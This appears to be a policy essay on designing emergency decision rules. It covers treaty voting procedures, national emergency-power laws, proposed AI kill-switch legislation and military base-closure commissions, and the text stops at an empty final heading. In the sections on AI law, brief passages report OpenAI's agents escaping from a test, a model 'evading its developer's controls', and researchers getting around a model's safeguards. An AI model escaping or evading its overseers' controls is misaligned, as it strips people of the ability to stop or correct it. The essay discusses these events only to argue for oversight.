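The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits without each government ratifying the change. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an "adjustment" by a vote of two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Six months after members receive formal notice, the adjustment binds all of them, including those that voted against it. A state that cannot accept the adjustment has to leave the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

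The double majority takes the veto away from individual states and gives one to each of the two camps. The procedure has allowed large changes. The original text cut the main CFCs by half, an adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996.

Members appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so it is unclear what a large country would do if it lost a vote. The possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to compromise, since they could not have stopped the measure. But substitutes were becoming available, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch, so agreement might have been easy anyway. The procedure covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding new ones requires an amendment that each state must ratify separately, as with the Kigali Amendment of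 2016.

Two rivals, A and B, could divide the members of an AI agreement into two camps in the same way, and require a majority of each camp to approve a response. This would stop a small ally from blocking a response. It would not help much if every state in A's camp votes as A tells it to.

### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, once had to wait for two thirds of governments to accept each amendment to its safety rules. Several sets adopted in the late 1960s and early 1970s never came into force, mostly because governments did not get round to accepting them. Newer conventions therefore use tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent. Once two thirds of the parties voting have adopted a technical amendment, it takes effect on a fixed date unless about a third of the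 parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time.

Tacit acceptance starts only after a text is adopted, and opponents stopped the IMO's net-zero framework before adoption. The framework would have limited greenhouse gas emissions from large ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits. In April 2025 the organisation's environment committee approved the text by 63 votes to 16. Before the adoption vote due that October, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

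An adjournment needs only a simple majority, so the opponents did not have to vote the framework down or gather a third of the parties to object afterwards. The 49 states that wanted to continue were well short of the two thirds needed for adoption, so the framework might have failed anyway. The motion delayed the decision until late 2026, leaving a year for more bargaining and more pressure on individual governments.

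### The WTO's missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) used the most demanding form of reversed default. Under the earlier trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. From 1995, the WTO's members adopted each ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The loser could appeal on points of law to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. Members adopted the Appellate Body's reports under the same rule.

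But members still appointed the judges by ordinary consensus. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their authority, missed deadlines and treated their own past rulings as binding. It opposed the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and blocked all appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the number of judges fell from three to one, too few to hear a new case, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020.

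The automatic rule then began to favour the losing country, because members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. The loser can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case unresolved. The European Union, China and others agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this helps only in disputes between countries that have joined. As with the Iran panel, a state could block the appointment of the people needed to carry out a decision it had no power to stop.

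### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, thinks that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Its staff have drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building one, published in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a director-general would run it. The council would need consensus for every "proactive" decision, and each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

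Requiring unanimity has opposite effects in different parts of the draft. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. If either side refuses, the training stops, so the more cautious state prevails when the two disagree.

Either country could block an inspection of its own territory, because the council must approve any "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a site where a party suspects a violation. Scher and colleagues model these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No state has yet requested an inspection under this rule, so nobody knows whether it would hold against a powerful country. MIRI's draft relies partly on each side's own intelligence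 services to make up for blocked inspections.

The draft's emergency power has a similar weakness. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of computer cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. If each member recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8, they will both approve the tighter limits in 64 percent of real emergencies. If the limits instead stayed in force until both members voted to lift them, they would remain in 96 percent of real emergencies, but also in about 4 percent of false ones. One country could then hold the other to a pointless restriction for years. An end date, perhaps six months after the change, would limit that harm without giving either side a veto on day 30.

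It is also unclear whether a council member could use its general veto to cancel an emergency change on the first day. Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", which suggests that it could. The treaty text should rule this out, because a 30-day emergency power offers no protection if one side can cancel it within an hour.

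The power belongs to a single official, the director-general, whom both member countries must agree on. The director-general serves a four-year term and can serve one more. Neither country alone can dismiss the director-general, but either could refuse to agree on a successor, and then nobody could use the emergency power. The budget has the same problem, because both countries must approve and fund it.

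According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft lets a state with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence take "protective actions" without the council's prior consent. These range from trade restrictions to targeted cyber or military strikes. Force is meant for emergencies or for when other methods have failed, and the council reviews it only afterwards. The draft therefore makes it harder to agree on an inspection than to launch a strike. A state whose rival has vetoed an inspection might conclude that other methods have failed. By the arithmetic above, letting either of two states act alone also produces the most false triggers, which is dangerous when the response could be to bomb a data centre.

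Another version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, replaces the two-member council with a fifteen-member one. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on it but no veto. A majority can order an inspection. If the council has not reached consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Six members could still prevent a vote by staying away, because the council needs ten present. The inspected country could also block an inspection by refusing to approve the inspectors, although the agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable names ready.

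Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because any agreement needs both the United States and China, and fewer members can change it more quickly. This argument is serious, since an outvoted superpower can refuse to comply, as Russia and China have done over Iran, and might not join at all under majority voting. But it is more convincing for permanent changes to the agreement than for an inspection or a temporary limit. A government may accept losing a vote on a measure that ends within months, especially if the same rule lets it inspect its rival. The parties could therefore keep unanimity for amendments and use a reversed default for inspections and emergency limits, with a yearly cap on inspections to prevent harassment. MIRI's fifteen-member version already caps them at 20 a year in any one country.

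### A checklist for drafters

States A and B should check the following places for a remaining veto before they sign.

| Where a veto can survive | How it has worked or could work | What A and B could write |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | In 2020 Council members denied that the United States could still give notice | Name the parties that may give notice, and state that only a completed withdrawal ends this right |
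| Dispute steps | Russia argued that the Europeans had not finished an earlier stage | Give each step a deadline, after which the next begins even if a party has boycotted it. In an emergency, skip these steps and argue later |
| Agenda and chair | Two Council presidents declined to act on the American notice, and IMO members adjourned before voting | Start the clock when the notice arrives, and allow no adjournment past the deadline |
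| Appointments | The United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body, and Russia and China kept the Iran panel without members | Name the engineers and their substitutes in an annex, and keep them in post until successors arrive |
| Budgets | Either member of MIRI's council could refuse to approve one | Continue last year's budget until both agree on a new one, and collect several years' money in advance |
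| Renewal | Russia and China vetoed the extension of the Iran panel | Let monitoring continue until both agree to end it |
| Withdrawal | MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, but a state could stop complying on the first day | Keep all duties in force during the notice period and until any current emergency ends, and list what the other side may do at once if a party stops complying |

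## Granting emergency powers at home without inviting abuse

Even if a treaty obliges State A to cut the power, its government needs authority under its own law to switch off a private company's data centre. A's legislature has to grant that authority before its political parties know which of them will use it.

Suppose a party expects to gain *R* from a response that works and to suffer harm *M* if the other party gets the powers and misuses them. If *q* is the chance that the other party will be in office, the first party should accept the law when R > qM. If *R* is 40 and *M* is 100, a party that thinks its opponents have a 30 percent chance of governing will accept, but the opponents, who put that party's chance at 70 percent, will refuse. If limits on the powers reduce *M* to 50, both will accept. A party that wants the law therefore has a selfish reason to accept limits on it. Delaying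 the law until after the next election, when neither side can be sure of its *q*, also helps, though an emergency might come sooner.

A law granting emergency powers has to specify who declares the emergency, who confirms it, what the government may then do, when the powers end and who reviews their use.

| Design | Declares | Confirms | Powers | End | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Germany, Article 48 | President, with a minister's signature | Nobody | Whatever was "necessary", including suspending seven basic rights | When the president or parliament revoked them | Parliament, which the president could dissolve |
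| US National Emergencies Act | President | Nobody | Those in more than 100 other statutes | After a year, unless the president renews | Courts, and Congress if it can override a veto |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, formally through the monarch | Both houses, within seven days | Almost anything a statute could do, with listed exceptions | After 30 days | Courts and Parliament |
| Bruce Ackerman's proposal | President | Congress, within a week or two | Mainly short detention of terrorism suspects | Every two months, unless a growing majority renews | Committees with an opposition majority |

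### Weimar's Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take the measures needed to restore public safety. He had to tell parliament, the Reichstag, which could revoke the measures by a simple majority. The article left the details to a later law, but the Reichstag never passed one.

The Reichstag's power to revoke emergency decrees failed as a check in July 1930. The Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plans, and President Hindenburg imposed them by decree. When the Reichstag voted 236 to 222 to revoke the decree, Hindenburg dissolved it and then issued a new version. At the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats tolerated later decrees because they feared something worse, and in 1932 Germany had about 60 emergency decrees and five ordinary laws. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag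 building, a decree suspended basic rights "until further notice", and it stayed in force until 1945.

Article 48 was only one cause. The republic's first president had used it more than a hundred times, partly to put down armed revolts, and after 1930 no coalition of democratic parties had a majority. But the article set no time limit on emergency measures, and the president could dissolve the only body able to stop him.

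### The American law and the veto

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could also end one at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature.

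The Supreme Court undid this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after his student visa expired, and the House of Representatives reversed that decision by itself, as the law allowed. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The emergency law had the same fault, because a concurrent resolution does not go to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Before *Chadha*, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency if every member voted. It now takes 290 and 67 if the president objects, so he can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

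In 2019 President Trump kept a national emergency in force after both houses of Congress had voted to end it. He had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border and received $1.375 billion. On 15 February he declared an emergency that let him use $3.6 billion meant for military construction. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, but he wanted to build faster. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required, and the emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

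Congress has successfully ended a national emergency by resolution once, when President Biden signed the resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Yearly expiry has been no stronger a check, because the president can renew an emergency alone. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the Iran emergency of November 1979. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, does little if the person who holds the power can also renew it.

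Courts offer another check. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drugs and the trade deficit and used them to impose tariffs on most of the world. The House majority put off a vote on ending the emergencies by adopting a rule that stopped days from counting towards the deadline, much as opponents of the shipping framework won by adjourning. In October the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs, but the House did not vote to end it. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down by 6 to 3 on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held that the emergency statute does not authorise tariffs, and did not decide whether there was an emergency.

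The ruling came more than ten months after the worldwide tariffs began, and by then importers had paid well over $100 billion. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a replacement tariff under a trade law that caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it. The Court had therefore pushed him to a statute with stronger limits. But no court could act in time to stop a wrongful one-day shutdown, so compensation afterwards is a more realistic protection in that case.

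### Why Britain left its emergency law unused

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has the strictest timetable of any law in the table. Ministers may make emergency regulations only if they are urgent and existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes, impose military service, or amend the Human Rights Act or the emergency law's own safeguards.

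In March 2020, UK ministers confined most people to their homes without using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. For the lockdown in England, they relied on the Public Health Act of 1984, whose urgent procedure let the rules take effect before Parliament had seen them. Ministers made the rules on 26 March, while Parliament was in recess, and the Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. Ministers also took the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in a few days. That Act had a two-year limit and provided for votes every six months.

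The government said the contingencies act's conditions were not met because it had seen the pandemic coming, had time to pass a new law and could use an old one. That is a reasonable reading of a statute designed as a last resort. A committee of MPs later argued that ministers could have used the act as a stopgap, which would have brought a vote by early April. Whatever their lawyers advised, ministers also had an obvious interest in avoiding monthly renewals. A demanding emergency law achieves little if the government can use an easier one for the same purpose, so an AI law needs a clause that prevents this.

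### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman looked for a way to stop emergencies from becoming permanent. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) he proposed letting the president act alone for a week or two while Congress met. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two months, and each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, rising from 60 to 70 to 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

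The figures below are for a chamber of 100 in which the government's party holds 55 seats.

| Extension | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government must win | Members who can end the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 0 of 45 | 50 |
| Next two | 60 | 5 of 45 | 41 |
| Next two | 70 | 15 of 45 | 31 |
| Every later two | 80 | 25 of 45 | 21 |

A government that will need 25 opposition votes in six months has a reason to behave well in the first week. Ackerman trusted this incentive more than judges, who he thought would hesitate to confront a president at the height of a crisis. The oversight committees he proposed, with opposition majorities, would give the 45 opposition members their own source of information.

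The drawback is that 21 members could end a response that the other 79 still thought necessary. They might sincerely oppose it or want a concession on an unrelated issue, and an adversary would need to win over fewer people at each two-month vote. Ackerman could reply that ordinary law should handle the danger once fewer than four fifths of the legislature are convinced by it. But he was thinking of terrorism, which he argued could shock a country like the United States but not destroy it. An uncontrolled AI system might destroy it, and could stay inactive until too few members supported renewing the emergency powers.

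Ackerman's rising majority requirement therefore suits powers over people better than powers over machines. If a minority ends detention without trial, the police must go back to ordinary warrants, but if it ends the isolation of a data centre that still contains a hostile program, there may be no second chance to isolate it. A and B could apply the requirement only to broad measures and let inspectors keep a site offline until it is cleared, subject to court review.

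### Whether emergencies damage democracy

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested the suspicion behind all these designs, that states of emergency endanger democracy. They compared periods with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, and found that a substantial decline in democracy was 75 percent more likely during an emergency. The increase is relative, so if a country's risk were 4 percent in an ordinary year, it would be 7 percent in an emergency year, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

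Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied constitutions, about nine in ten of which contain emergency provisions. They scored how easily each one lets the executive declare an emergency and how much extra power the executive then gains. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they compared these scores with deaths in natural disasters, allowing for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more power, contrary to what they had expected. The effect was stronger where declaring an emergency was easy. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

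Neither result proves that emergency powers cause the harm. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has a strong reason to declare an emergency. In India, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's intentions came before the declaration. A court annulled her election for malpractice in June 1975, and within two weeks her government had declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Turkey faced a real danger when soldiers attempted a coup in July 2016. But the emergency that followed lasted two years, during which the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that enlarged the president's powers.

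Bjørnskov and Voigt studied natural disasters, whose timing politicians don't control, so their finding is hard to explain by would-be autocrats choosing the moment. It could still reflect something else about the countries that write such constitutions, such as weak public services. Some leaders probably invent emergencies, and others exploit real ones. Letting a body outside the government declare the emergency deals with the first problem, while keeping the powers narrow and requiring outside approval to renew them deals with the second.

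In 1978, India replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for a national emergency. It also required two thirds of those voting in each house of parliament to approve any emergency within a month and again every six months. No government has declared a national emergency since, though India has also had no crisis quite like that of 1975.

### What governments can now order an AI developer to do

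Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order providers of general-purpose AI models to restrict, withdraw or recall them, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. This power covers models on the European market and might not reach one running only inside its developer's laboratory abroad. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service.

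The United States has no law for this purpose, but a government order has already led a company to take two models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), so it disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 13 June 2026). By 24 June the government was facing a lawsuit over the restriction (Hale, *'Way out of line'*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after its own review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

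A comparison with the five choices shows that one department declared the emergency, decided what to restrict and judged when to stop. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, sees the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. The government has since written a framework for AI models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. As of October the government had not published the text, so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. An opposition party cannot consent to rules it has not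 seen, and State B's inspectors might find that State A's law forbids the access A has promised.

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), recommended settling such matters beforehand through plans for specific scenarios, written triggers for activating them, a clear division of work between agencies, and regular drills.

### Bills and drafts of 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill of September 2025 is closer to a licence than to an emergency power. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying.

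The AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency power over AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, days after the escape of OpenAI's agents became public. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

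The requirement to build the switch is valuable by itself, because an order is useless if nobody can carry it out. But all three officials serve the same president, so consultation among them does not protect the opposition. Leaving the definition of an emergency to an agency also lets a later administration widen it or make it meaningless.

A September draft from Senate negotiators would also let the government block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, summarising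 Politico's reporting). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Because this test concerns risk, officials could act before any damage occurred, but a developer could still contest the risk estimate. The draft relies on independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay, to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. At the growth rate assumed for the draft treaty clause, the number of affected sites would grow from one to about 4,000 in that time.

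### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, Amodei went further than his company's draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI systems improving themselves without people, and control of the industry's overall pace. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", whereas the June order had no such process.

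Amodei suggests slowing self-improvement with a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and it has moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei doesn't think such voluntary measures are enough, since a single company's defection could endanger the public.

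Extending the power to internal training matters for an emergency agreement because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, before any release. But "unacceptable risk" is a much looser standard than a threshold of a billion dollars or 50 casualties, and it would let a hostile administration harass a company it disliked. Careful procedure can limit such abuse when officials are deciding whether to approve a release next month, but a one-day shutdown has to take effect before a hearing can be held.

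David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while ordinary businesses with many small custom models cannot. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had proposed product liability instead of official approval.

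Sacks has a point about evaluators and audits, which cost money every year even when nothing goes wrong. His objection is weaker against an emergency power, which costs little until somebody uses it. Liability might make a developer more careful, but courts award damages only after the harm, and they cannot collect from a company the disaster has ruined. His objection is still a good reason to name the sites and the size of operation an emergency law covers, so that large companies cannot use the law to shut down small competitors.

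Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation, so supporters would need enough votes to override the veto. Congress needs a two-thirds majority to pass a better emergency law over a president's veto, just as it does to end an emergency the president wants to continue.

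### A clause for State A

The governing party in A wants speed, and the opposition wants to be sure that a shutdown cannot become a way of governing. They could agree on this text, provided that B passes a matching law:

> (1) When the engineers appointed under the agreement make the required finding, the head of the national cyber agency shall order the listed data centres to cut their power for 24 hours. No minister may delay or cancel the order. (2) The agency may require operators to preserve logs, admit inspectors and keep uncleared sites off outside networks. This law gives no power to detain anyone, restrict speech or assembly, postpone an election, dissolve the legislature, or take over a company, its models or its customers' data. (3) The legislature shall meet within 48 hours, remotely if necessary. The government may extend the shutdown to seven days in total. The legislature must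 approve each later extension, of at most 30 days, in a vote without amendments. The first two need a simple majority and any after that need 60 percent. If no vote takes place, the shutdown ends. (4) If a site stays off outside networks after a shutdown ends, its owner may go to court, which shall rule within three days. (5) The government shall not use any other law to impose or prolong these measures, and shall not begin a new shutdown on the same evidence. (6) A committee with an opposition chair and majority shall see all the evidence and publish its findings within 60 days. The state shall compensate owners for losses from a false alarm. (7) This law, and any amendment to it, takes effect after the next general election.

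A shutdown requires a finding by the engineers instead of a political declaration, so a government cannot start one merely because it is convenient. No vote can block the first day of a shutdown, so A can keep its promise to B. A minority of just over 40 percent could end a long shutdown, but it could not reconnect a site that inspectors still distrust. The weakest part is the ban on using other laws. A later legislature could drop it, as Congress dropped its deficit targets, although clause 7 at least makes the government face the voters before it benefits.

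Legislators, journalists and the other state should watch for these signs of abuse:

- the government acts before the engineers report, or will not publish what they found
- orders reach a newspaper, a political party or a company with no link to the suspect software
- firms close to the government get exemptions that others do not
- the legislature cannot meet, or its chair will not schedule the vote
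- the same restrictions return under another law as the deadline approaches
- the government dismisses judges, inspectors or members of the review committee
- an election or referendum goes ahead while the powers restrict one side

An opposition could also allege abuse to stop a shutdown that the country needs, as the opposition in each capital does in the hypothetical case. The committee should receive the engineers' signed finding at the same time as the cyber agency, so that its opposition members can say within hours whether the emergency is real.

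## Using commissions and up-or-down votes to limit factional bargaining

State A's draft law shuts down "the listed data centres", so somebody has to write the list. Most legislators may agree that the country needs a list, but each would rather leave out the site that employs their own voters. If they vote on the sites one at a time, the list could end up empty. An up-or-down vote, in which a legislature accepts or rejects a whole package without amendments, can prevent this. The US Congress used this approach to close 121 major military bases.

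### Why a package can pass when none of its parts can

Suppose five districts lie in a ring around a lake, and each has a military base the country no longer needs. Closing one base saves each district 3 units of tax, but the lost jobs cost the base's own district 6 units and each of the two neighbouring districts, where some of the staff live, 4 units. The table gives the net effect on each district.

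| Closure | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | −3 | −1 | +3 | +3 | −1 | 2 of 5 |
| Base 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | +3 | +3 | 2 of 5 |
| Base 3 | +3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | +3 | 2 of 5 |
| Base 4 | +3 | +3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 of 5 |
| Base 5 | −1 | +3 | +3 | −1 | −3 | 2 of 5 |
| All five | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 of 5 |

Each closure would leave the country better off by 1, but voted on separately, each fails by three votes to two. A package of all five closures passes unanimously, but only if nobody can amend it. Otherwise, the three members who oppose closing Base 1 would vote to take it off the list, and the other four bases would come off in the same way.

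In a real legislature, closing a base may hurt only one or two districts, and the rest could outvote them. But members can promise to defend one another's bases, which has much the same result.

The timing of the vote also matters. If a commission is going to pick one base at random, each district has an expected gain of 0.2, so all five have a reason to authorise it. Once the commission names the base, three of them will want to cancel.

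The drawback is that a package vote gives power to whoever writes the package. An extra item that left every district worse off by 0.5 would pass with the five closures, although all five members would reject it if they voted on it separately.

### How the United States closed military bases

In 1977 Congress required the Pentagon to carry out long assessments before closing a large base, and opponents could challenge these in court. Large closures effectively stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. Congress found a way around its own obstacle in 1988. Robyn (2023), in *Speaker McCarthy*, credits the design to Dick Armey, a Republican congressman from Texas. From 1991 it worked like this:

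1. The Pentagon publishes its criteria before it names any base. For the 2005 round, Congress wrote them into law and ranked military value above savings.
2. The defence secretary submits a list of bases to close or "realign", which usually means moving units elsewhere. Congress's audit office, the GAO, checks the data.
3. An independent commission holds public hearings, visits bases and changes the list. It can add bases as well as remove them, but adding one takes extra steps. The president appoints the commissioners after consulting congressional leaders, and the Senate confirms them.
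4. The president accepts the whole list or returns it to the commission. If he never sends a list to Congress, the round ends.
5. The closures go ahead unless Congress enacts a joint resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list. The president can veto the resolution, as he can one that ends an emergency.
6. The Pentagon must begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

The 1988 round was simpler. A commission appointed by the defence secretary wrote the list itself, and he had to accept or reject all of it.

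| Round | Major bases closed | Net cost of carrying it out, in billions of 2024 dollars | Pentagon's estimate of yearly savings, in billions | Vote on rejecting the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 1.1 | 1.0 | House, 43 to 381 |
| 1991 | 26 | −3.5 (a saving) | 2.3 | House, 60 to 364 |
| 1993 | 28 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Senate, 12 to 83 |
| 1995 | 27 | 1.0 | 1.9 | House, 75 to 343 |
| 2005 | 24 | 29.1 | 4.0 | House, 85 to 324 |

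The net costs come from *Base Instincts* (2025), a report by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending. These figures include savings made during each round, but not later savings. The yearly savings are less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) notes that the GAO audited the $12 billion total in 2022 and thought it was unlikely to still be valid, and that the Pentagon admitted its records were incomplete.

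No attempt to reject a list came close to succeeding. Senator Arlen Specter sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1994. In May 2004 the House voted 259 to 162 to delay the next round until 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, but the delay did not become law.

In 1995, the year before he ran for re-election, President Clinton had more success by accepting the whole list but arranging for contractors to take over some of the work at two air force depots due to close, in California and Texas. Republicans accused him of politicising the process, and Congress did not authorise another round until 2001.

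That round, in 2005, shows that a package can become more expensive when the people drafting it have other aims. One-time costs rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, and 14 of the 182 recommendations accounted for 72 percent of the increase, according to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012). GAO later reported that construction alone went from $13.2 billion to $24.5 billion. The Pentagon had used the round to reorganise its forces and put up new buildings, and one of its officials later said it had used the process as "a recapitalization tool". Congress could not strike out the expensive items without rejecting everything else.

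### Why Congress has refused another round

The Pentagon asked for a new round of base closures every year from 2012 to 2017. Congress refused each time, and the Pentagon has not asked since. Senator Claire McCaskill, who led the subcommittee in charge, said there was "absolutely no room for compromise," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For 2019, Congress also barred the Pentagon from spending money to plan a round.

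The 2005 overrun is one reason. Another is that the procedure protects members from blame for the closure list but not for creating the commission, which requires a vote on an ordinary bill. Taxpayers for Common Sense thinks members overrate the danger to their districts. In the counties with major closures in 2005, unemployment fell by more than the national average over the following decade, and incomes rose by almost as much. But these figures are averages, and a member's own district could do worse.

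Agreement on the goal has weakened too. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but the GAO found the method unreliable. A 2020 Pentagon study that used a different method found that the Navy and Marine Corps were mostly short of space.

Proposals in 2025 and 2026 have not changed this. In May 2025, Taxpayers for Common Sense called for a new round of base closures, but the base-closure title of a House subcommittee's draft of the 2027 defence bill only funds the existing closure account (House Armed Services Committee, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Members of Congress have gone back to defending sites one by one. The Army planned to close 29 museums until Congress made it review them (Association of Defense Communities, *Army Museum Closure Halted*, 2026). Members had spoken up for museums in their own states (Office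 of Rep. Strickland, *Congress Halts Army Plan to Close Museums Holding Irreplaceable History*). In June 2026, House members also tried to stop cuts at military hospitals and clinics (Kime, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*, 2026).

Some members of Congress also suspect the military of bypassing them. A law restricts moves of more than 1,000 service members from a base. That same month, Missouri's delegation objected to a reported Army proposal to move basic training out of Fort Leonard Wood in smaller groups, saying it risked a "de facto" closure process (Office of Rep. Alford (2026)). The Department of Defense's proposed law, *Standing Authority for Conveyance and Leaseback of Real Property*, would let the department sell property on the defence secretary's own finding, with 14 days' notice to Congress and no commission.

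### Trade agreements and the Medicare board

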